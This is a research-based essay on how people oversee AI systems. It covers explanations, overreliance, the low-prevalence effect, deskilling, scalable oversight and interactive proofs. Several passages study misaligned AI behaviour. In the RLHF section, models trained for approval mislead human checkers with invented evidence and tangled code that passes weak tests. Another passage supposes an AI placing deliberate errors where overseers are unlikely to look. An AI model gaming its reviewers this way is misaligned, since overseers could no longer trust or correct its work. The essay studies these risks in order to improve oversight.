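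People could look at how a model works instead of waiting for it to fail. An *interpretable* model has a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules, while a *black box* is either too complicated for anyone to follow or a trade secret. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that using an interpretable model often requires no loss of accuracy. This claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something meaningful, such as age or income. Simple and complex methods often perform about equally once someone has prepared such data well.

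Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. According to Rudin, a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is just as accurate. The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of 130-item forms contain at least one error. Judges also may not know that COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is. If they could read the model, they would see this and could allow for it.

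Being able to read a model can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. The team made much larger gains by reading its models, noticing false assumptions and errors in the data, and correcting them. The most accurate models it found were simple.

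Rudin is more skeptical of explanations added to a black box afterwards. Many of these come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the simpler model always behaved like the original, it could replace it. If it agrees 90 percent of the time, users don't know which tenth of its explanations to ignore. Other methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer. In one example, the highlights for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost the same, so they show which parts of the image mattered but not why the network classified it as a husky.

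Rudin claims only that work in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, not that a simple model is always as good. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes a little further and says it is unclear whether such a problem exists. It accepts that black boxes can be fine for low-stakes uses such as online advertising.

The argument is much weaker for images and language. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, unlike a column labelled "age". Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better in computer vision, but thinks developers can still build in some kinds of interpretability without losing accuracy. The gap is even wider for language models, since nobody has a short list of rules that can summarise a contract or debug a program. A developer who wants those abilities can't avoid the tradeoff by choosing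 a simple model that is just as good.

A model with a simple form can still be hard for people to follow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out by hand what such models would predict, and how a prediction would change if an input changed. People made more mistakes when the calculation took more steps.

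People who can follow how a model works may be worse at noticing its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate apartment prices in New York with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. The researchers mostly chose apartments for which both versions gave the same price, so that any difference in what people did would come from how they presented the model.

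People who saw the model's formula, which used two facts about each apartment, were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw a black-box model that used eight facts. On average, their adjustments made the estimates worse, so following the model more closely would have helped.

The model's formula added $350,000 per bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it set far too high a price for an apartment the researchers invented with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula gave estimates closer to that price than people who couldn't. A second experiment with prices closer to the US median gave the same result.

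In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the strange layout, and that guessing the model's output beforehand had pulled their final estimates upwards. In a fourth experiment, they removed those guesses and warned some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model when they got no warning. People who were warned corrected the price more, and the formula made no significant difference to them.

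These participants were members of the public using one kind of model for one task, so experts may behave differently. The formula was also very useful to the researchers, who read it, saw how heavily the model weighted bathrooms, and designed apartments to exploit this weakness. A developer with time to study a model can use transparency in the same way, but someone who has to judge one apartment after another may get much less from it.

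### Explanations for individual answers

Many developers hope that an AI that explains its answers will help people notice when it is wrong. In early experiments, people did better with explanations than without any AI. But the AI was usually much more accurate than the people, so the explanations may only have persuaded them to follow it, rather than helped them spot its mistakes. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with the AI's explanations, which was still below the AI's own 87.0 percent.

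In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the reasoning questions right. Participants judging reviews got a bonus for very high scores, which they couldn't reach just by copying the AI.

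On the beer reviews, people alone were 82 percent accurate. When they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, they reached 89 percent, which was better than people or the AI did alone. With highlighted words as an explanation, they reached 88 percent. On the other tasks, too, explanations did not improve accuracy significantly more than confidence did. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer helped people when that answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

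Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that argued for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People became less likely to follow uncertain advice, but their final decisions were no more accurate, perhaps because doubting an answer doesn't help people find the right one. In the review tasks, explanations from a human expert did no better than the AI's own. Yet 70 percent of participants in the beer task found the AI helpful with the expert explanations, compared with 57 percent when it showed only its confidence, so user satisfaction would have misled a developer who relied on it.

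Fok and Weld argue that such failures occur because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. They compare a useful explanation to the *certificate* in a hard computing problem. Finding a way to colour a large network with three colours so that no linked points match may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each link once.

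Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations did not allow verification in 24 of these. In 21 of the 24, the human-AI team failed to beat whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The team succeeded in the other three, but people did equally well without the explanations. In all five results where the explanations did allow verification, the team beat both the person and the AI. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, so hindsight might have influenced the sorting.

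The type of explanation matters less than whether the reader can use it to check the AI's answer. One highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check where Einstein was born, but the highlighted praise in the film review example isn't enough to check the AI's answer. Even an obviously bad explanation has limited use. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But it could still be right, and the doctor has to examine the scan from scratch to find out.

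An explanation can help people even if it doesn't let them verify an answer completely. Fok and Weld suggest that a drawn path covering 90 percent of a maze might still save enough work to improve decisions. On this view, an explanation's value depends on how much effort it saves.

### What a check costs

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed and tested the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain by checking. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the answer.

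Suppose an AI has an error rate of *e*, a check catches a fraction *c* of errors, and catching an error is worth *v*. Checking is worthwhile if *e* × *c* × *v* is greater than the value of the time and effort it takes. A better explanation can reduce that time and effort or raise *c*, and higher stakes raise *v*.

The researchers gave people mazes and asked which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake. The five experiments had 731 participants in total, and varied one part of the calculation at a time:

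- **Difficulty of the task.** In mazes of 10 by 10 squares and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route didn't clearly reduce overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50 it did, and people's answers also became more accurate.
- **Difficulty of the explanation.** Some people got the route in words ("left, up, right" and so on) instead of highlighting. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who got no explanation.
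- **Visibility of the error.** In one version, the route turned blue after passing through a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong answer, although the group had only 15 people.
- **Reward.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze paid 50 cents than when it paid 1 cent.

People in the last experiment could have little financial reason to check the AI's answer, which meant tracing a route through 2,500 squares. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, even a perfect check is worth at most 10 cents when a correct maze pays 50 cents, and at most a fifth of a cent when it pays 1 cent.

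In another experiment, people could spend part of their payment on the highlighted route. They paid about 17 more credits out of 100 for it in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. So they seem to have had a fair idea of which explanations would save them work.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think this could explain the disappointing results with reviews and law questions. Judging a review takes about 17 seconds, so an explanation can't save much time. An argument about a law question may be nearly as hard to assess as the question itself. Their account is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

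The mazes also make explanations look better than they should, because every wrong answer came with a route that visibly broke the rules. Real explanations can be wrong without an error as obvious as a path through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know how far their results extend to imperfect explanations, high-stakes work or open-ended tasks.

Much of what language models produce is open-ended, so applying these results to them takes some guesswork. Readers can probably check a factual claim quickly if the model quotes the sentence that supports it from a source they trust. If the model only names a 300-page report, they still have to do most of the searching. Similarly, a programmer given a paragraph on why a function should work still has to check the logic, while a test with a known correct answer can expose an error in seconds, though passing one test doesn't prove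 that the code is right.

The effort that checking takes also helps explain the results of the apartment experiments. The formula showed people exactly how the model reached its price, but it didn't make the price any easier to check, because they still had to notice the extra bathrooms and estimate what such an odd apartment would sell for. The warning didn't explain how the model worked, but it drew people's attention to the fact they needed, and they corrected more of the error.

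## Why people catch fewer errors as the AI improves

A better AI makes fewer mistakes, so people have less reason to check it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made the same argument about the operators of industrial plants and aircraft, whose work computers were taking over.

Bainbridge observed that engineers installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to make sure it was working. Experiments had already shown that when very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who have to take over will be out of practice and will probably face an unusual fault. If the computer weighs more information than a person can, and faster,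 nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

The catch rate might fall because people make less effort, overlook errors when they are rare, lose skills they no longer use, or run out of time. Later research bears on all four reasons, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

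### Less effort when the advice is usually right

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a model in which a recruiter can either follow an AI's assessment of a candidate or make the effort to find out the truth. The recruiter investigates only if the AI leaves enough doubt. The recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because they always investigate, or with a perfect AI, because they never investigate and its advice is always right. If the AI is somewhere between useless and perfect, the recruiter sometimes follows wrong advice, so a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. The model exaggerates the benefit of effort, since real recruiters who investigate still misjudge some candidates.

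To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to choose candidates for a software job that needed strong mathematics. Each judged 44 applications, built from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first twelve applications were practice, with feedback. The results cover the other 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. In the table, the figures for recruiters with AI are the average without AI plus the estimated effect.

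| AI | Agreed with the AI | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent over 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The number of clicks, a second measure of effort, did not differ reliably. The accuracy result is less certain, because the one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI had a clearer advantage only on a ten-point score that also counted how confident they were, and even that result was borderline (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 with more adjustments).

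Dell’Acqua doesn't report a catch rate, but the averages imply one. Each decision was yes or no, so overriding wrong advice always gave the right answer. It follows that

wrong advice overridden = (correct decisions − agreement + AI's error rate) ÷ 2

Per hundred applications, recruiters overrode about 24 of the weaker AI's 25 errors but only about 8 of the better AI's 15, so the share of errors they caught fell from roughly 95 to 52 percent. Recruiters with the weaker AI also overrode about 23 correct recommendations, and those with the better AI about 18, which is why both groups ended up with nearly the same accuracy. These estimates are rough, and 95 percent looks too high for people who were right only 72 percent of the time alone, but the share of errors caught did fall, as the theory predicts.

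Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have been right 85 percent of the time if nobody had overridden it. On that view, the recruiters' problem was intervening too much. Even recruiters with the perfect AI overrode it about 15 percent of the time. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a similar pattern in earlier research, in which people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but not by as much as the improvement warrants. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because recruiters read that one AI performed "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have mattered more than the percentages. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

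### Rare errors are easier to miss

People tend to overlook things that seldom appear, even when they try hard. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises early experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did.

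*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test two possible explanations for the misses. When targets were rare, people reliably wanted more evidence before answering "present", but they did not reliably become worse at telling targets from other items. Radiologists and airport screeners raised their standard of evidence about as much as novices did. Some increase is sensible, because a doubtful shape in a suitcase is less likely to be a weapon when weapons are rare. It becomes a problem when missing a weapon is much worse than opening a harmless bag.

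Surprisingly, the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which may strengthen their expectation of finding nothing. The size of the effect is uncertain because more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data and smaller studies reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses to wandering attention, which is closer to Bainbridge's account.

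Someone looking for an AI's errors has a similar task, and those errors become rarer as the AI improves. But these experiments used letters, shapes, baggage and medical images, whereas a flaw in a contract or a program may not be obvious even to someone who looks straight at it.

The figures from Wolfe's experiments also show why a falling catch rate isn't necessarily a problem. In a thousand images, people who miss 7 percent of 500 targets miss 35, while people who miss 30 percent of 10 targets miss only 3. If the targets were an AI's errors, far fewer would go undetected with the better AI, even though people missed about four times the share.

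### Skills that fade without practice

Overseers may lose the skill to recognise mistakes if the AI does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting growths. The centres then used the software on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

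Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was a before-and-after comparison over about six months, so something other than the software may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the patients may have been different or the doctors busier. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, no better than their unaided rate before it arrived. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination didn't change.

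The software was also off for nearly half of the later examinations, so the doctors still had plenty of unaided practice. Bainbridge had suggested that a short period of manual control in each shift could maintain operators' skills, and these doctors had much more. Three months of reduced practice seems unlikely to explain such a large fall in doctors with an average of 27 years' experience. They may have paid less attention without the software, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, or differences between the patients may explain the fall.

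Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software, and counted the examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of examinations before the software, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterward. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software, then to 36.3 percent without it. After the researchers adjusted for which doctors did the examinations, the first and last of these figures did not differ significantly, so there was no clear sign that the less experienced doctors had lost skill or learned anything lasting.

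Thirteen doctors is a small group, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations after the software was gone. The results for experienced doctors are consistent with a small decline, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling by medical AI only in the Polish study. Both studies measured how well doctors find growths on their own, which is only part of what they need to catch the software's mistakes.

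### More output than people can review

An AI can also lower the catch rate by producing more. Suppose a reviewer has time to read 100 reports a week and catches 60 percent of the errors in them. If an AI writes 100 reports a week and 10 contain an error, the reviewer misses four. A better AI writes 1,000 reports a week, and only 5 percent, or 50, contain an error. The reviewer still reads 100, catches three of the five errors in them, and leaves 47 undetected overall. The catch rate has dropped from 60 to 6 percent, although the reviewer is as careful and skilled as before. The share of all reports with an undetected error has also risen, from 4 to 4.7 percent.

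The reviewer could do much better by choosing which reports to read. If 40 of the 50 errors are in the 100 reports where the AI states the least confidence, the reviewer can catch 24 errors in the same reading time and miss 26. Skimming all 1,000 reports might also work, but only for errors that show up at a glance.

There is less controlled evidence on this than on effort or rare targets. The problem follows largely from arithmetic, and the harm depends on how much the extra output is worth. Bainbridge saw it in computers that decide too quickly for an operator to follow. Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor the details, the computer has to use methods and a pace the person can follow, even if they are less efficient. This is an early argument for giving up some performance to make a system checkable.

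### Do people and AI do better together?

If people miss more errors as AI improves, adding a person to a good AI may achieve little. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports effects as *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

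When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Researchers tested people on several tasks with an AI that was 73 percent accurate. People's accuracy at classifying birds was 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Their accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews rose from 55 percent alone to 69 percent with the AI, but they would have done better to copy the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

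Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked at generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but dividing the work may not be the cause, because the experiments differed in many other ways. The researchers had AI agents find the studies and extract the data, and checked only 30 papers at each stage.

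The comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because a team has to beat whichever scored higher, the person or the AI. When the two are about equally good, luck helps decide which that is. This unfairness probably doesn't explain a loss as large as the one found when the AI was better. But the loss need not come from missed errors, since a team can do worse than a good AI either because people accept its wrong answers or because they reject its right ones, and the recruiters did both.

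A large trial in routine care had more encouraging results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 women in Sweden who were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, so the share of cancers missed was about a quarter lower. They raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to the medical news site ecancer.

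Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Much of the gain therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. The trial also had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. It does show that a team can miss fewer cancers with AI than without it, even if the radiologists' catch rate falls.

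### When a lower catch rate does harm

If all errors are equally harmful, only the number that get through matters, and a good enough AI reduces that number however careless its overseer becomes. If an AI and its overseer together let through four errors per hundred cases, a replacement AI that makes fewer than four will do better even if nobody checks it. This reasoning fails if the remaining errors are unusually harmful, happen all at once or are deliberate.

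Halving the number of undetected errors doesn't reduce the total damage if each remaining error does three times as much, and people don't necessarily notice the worst errors. In an experiment described in *Putting a human in the loop*, people could correct an algorithm's estimates of how well others had performed. They adjusted 60 percent of the least accurate quarter of the estimates, compared with 64 percent of the rest. When they did adjust an estimate, they made smaller corrections to the larger errors.

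Errors that occur close together are dangerous for a different reason. A diagnostic system that fails on a random 1 percent of patients all year has about the same yearly error rate as one that works perfectly until a faulty update, then fails on everyone for three or four days. But the damage from the second system depends on how soon somebody catches the failure, and overseers who have seen only good advice may be slow to notice.

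Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated a breakdown of this kind in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI, and told them it was 96 percent accurate. The AI was right on 90 percent of the first block of ten recordings, then on 60 percent, 50 percent and none in the blocks that followed. Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Because all the advice in the last block was wrong, their catch rate there was also 58 percent.

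Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked whether anything had changed. Real breakdowns may look different, and doctors normally have more information about a patient than one recording. But this AI went from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 cases, which should have been easier to notice than a subtler fault.

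A deliberate error is worse still, because whoever plans it can pick a case that nobody is likely to check. An overseer who catches 90 percent of accidental errors might catch no deliberate ones. The planner could be a person who has tampered with the system or, in principle, an AI pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. A long record of good behaviour would help either, since it gives the overseer less reason to check. The recruiter and heart-sound experiments provide little evidence about this danger, because nobody chose the errors to escape notice.

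### Remedies that researchers have tested

One way to help people find rare targets is to plant more of them. Airport scanners in many countries project fake weapons into images of real luggage, and screeners who spot one learn that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried something similar with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only one in ten ordinary displays contained a T. The researchers added 50 displays to every 250 ordinary ones, either in a block or scattered among them, and showed students the answer after each. With these additions, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

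In another experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit was largest for the letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at items that resembled the planted letter but did not inspect more items overall, which may explain the result. This is a serious limitation for overseeing AI, because planting copies of errors a company has already seen may do little to help reviewers find new kinds.

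Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers straight away which errors were planted, as airports do, may avoid some of that distrust, but checking planted errors still takes time that reviewers could spend on real cases.

Many other remedies have had little success. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues report that showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at didn't help, and that results for adding a second searcher are mixed.

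Another popular idea is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues required this of half their participants, and it did not improve performance overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, those who answered first were 52 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the advice first. They often gave up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Their initial answers had not got worse during the experiment, but their confidence in those answers had fallen faster than their trust in the AI. With only 24 people in each group, the harm in the last block may not replicate.

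Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving part of the job to hospitals and developers, who can look for unusual shifts across thousands of patients. A doctor who sees one patient at a time may be unable to notice them. Bainbridge likewise recommended automatic alarms for rare failures, and wanted systems to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse. Alarms don't depend on someone watching a screen for hours, but somebody still has to notice if an alarm stops working.

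## What changes when the AI is stronger than its overseer

The accept-or-solve model suits a doctor using narrow software. It assumes that the person can do the task well without the AI, that the AI reports its confidence honestly, that its errors are not designed to get past whoever checks them, and that somebody eventually finds out which decisions were right. All four assumptions are doubtful when the AI is much better at the task than its overseer. Even if only the first fails, the original reason for giving up accuracy no longer holds.

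### When the person can't do the task

A person in the model accepts advice if the AI's confidence is at least *a* − λ/(1 + β). With the earlier values for effort (λ = 0.5) and the penalty for mistakes (β = 1), someone who is right 60 percent of the time (*a* = 0.6) has a threshold of 0.35. A classifier that picks the more likely of two options is always at least 50 percent confident in it, so this person accepts all of its advice.

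The more accurate model is then always better, because there are no ignored cases on which a developer could let a model get worse. Bansal and colleagues didn't simulate anyone this weak. Their least accurate person was right 80 percent of the time, which puts the threshold at 0.55.

Raising the stakes hardly changes this. As β grows, the threshold rises towards the person's own accuracy but never passes it. Even if mistakes were ruinous, this person would override the AI only when its confidence was below 60 percent. If the AI chooses among many options, its confidence can fall below 35 percent, and the person will sometimes take over. For a task the person can't do at all, such as designing a new enzyme, the threshold is below zero, so the person would never override the AI.

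The model leaves out the option to decline the advice and do nothing. A company can leave a reactor unbuilt if it doesn't trust the design. If declining scores 0, accepting is better when the AI's confidence is above β/(1 + β), and the person's skill no longer matters. With β = 5, that threshold is about 0.83. In the earlier worked example, Model 1 had 60 cases at 90 percent confidence and the less accurate Model 2 had 80. Each of those cases is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so Model 1 scores 24 per hundred cases and Model 2 scores 32. The less accurate model scores higher again, even with an overseer who can't do the work. But the overseer gives up the AI's help on the remaining cases and has to trust its stated confidence completely.

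Developers may also assume that the overseer is competent. Google DeepMind's argument that its models were unable to scheme effectively relied on the claim that people oversee AI systems at least as well as they oversee employees. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company asserted this without demonstrating it.

### Confidence and results that nobody can mark

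To check whether an AI's confidence matches its accuracy, developers need to know the right answers. They can get these for problems that people can solve or test, but often not for the problems where a stronger AI would be most useful. When an AI is 95 percent confident that each of twenty reactor designs will work, about one should fail if its confidence is accurate, but it may take decades to find out how many do. Good calibration on exam questions may not carry over to reactor designs.

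Team utility has the same problem, because nobody can calculate it without knowing which decisions were right. Bansal and colleagues recommend expected utility partly for situations where results arrive late, but their formula still uses the correct answer for each case.

Researchers call the problem of supervising increasingly powerful AI *scalable oversight*. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes the worry that people will no longer be able to verify a model's outputs efficiently, and so won't know whether it is behaving as intended. Judging work is often, but not always, easier than doing it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists the exceptions as a weakness that several safety methods may share. If they do, combining those methods would help less than it seems.

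### Training for approval

Developers can measure whether people approve of a model's answers even when they can't measure whether the answers are right. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings. They then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. If people overlook some kinds of error, this training can reward answers containing those errors as much as right answers.

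Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder to catch. They used two small language models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They trained one version of it with a scoring model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a scoring model based on chatbot users' preferences. The other model wrote programs and was rewarded when a program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

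The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew how to program. These people judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Change in approval of all answers |
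|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

After training, people approved more of the model's work, but it was barely more accurate. The share of errors they caught fell from 59 to 35 percent and from 53 to 30 percent in the reading tasks, and from 70 to 52 percent in programming. Less effort doesn't explain this, since readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

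After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58 percent for the untrained model's program. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actually being right, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

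Later work casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading model saw only the start of each story, which in about 87 percent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reading model therefore couldn't learn to be right. The scoring models didn't see the story at all, so they couldn't have rewarded it for being right.

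When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave both sides the full story, training on chatbot users' preferences raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they kept the newer model but removed most of the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model still didn't gain reward while losing accuracy. So the missing text explains much of the original result, but perhaps not all of it. They corrected only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

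The first author said the scoring models lacked the story because human judges in earlier research had not seen all of it either. Withholding the story is a fair way to imitate an overseer who can't check the work. But a stronger AI would usually know more than its overseer, and the reading model mostly didn't know the answer. Once it could find the answer, telling the truth earned more reward than bluffing. The experiment is therefore best read as showing what training for approval can do when a model can't earn reward by being honest. The same situation might arise with advanced AI on questions where the model knows the answer but no scorer can recognise it.

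### A check that costs less than the work

If the overseer can't do the task, a less accurate model can be the better choice only if checking its answers takes less work than redoing the task. Computer scientists study such checks as *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover before accepting its claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the idea to a person questioning a language model, and allows for the person making mistakes.

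One of their examples is a claim about the product of two large tables of numbers. A person can check it by multiplying both the claimed product and the original tables by the same random column of zeros and ones, then comparing the results. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying the two tables together. If the claim is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, no matter how the AI produced the claim. A wrong claim has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such checks, if they are done perfectly.

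A person who does each check correctly 90 percent of the time can miss a wrong claim up to 55 percent of the time on a single check (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), and up to about 5 percent of the time over five checks. But a correct claim might have only a 59 percent chance of surviving all five (0.9 to the fifth power). Each extra check makes a wrong claim less likely to get through, but also gives the person another chance to reject a correct one by mistake.

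Random checks save much less work when a claim can be wrong in just one place. Zhang and colleagues also describe an organiser who spot-checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule breaks just one of 100 requirements, the organiser has to check 95 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Their method can pick the same requirement more than once, which raises the number to nearly 300 checks, so going through the whole list would be easier. A single flaw in a long program causes the same difficulty.

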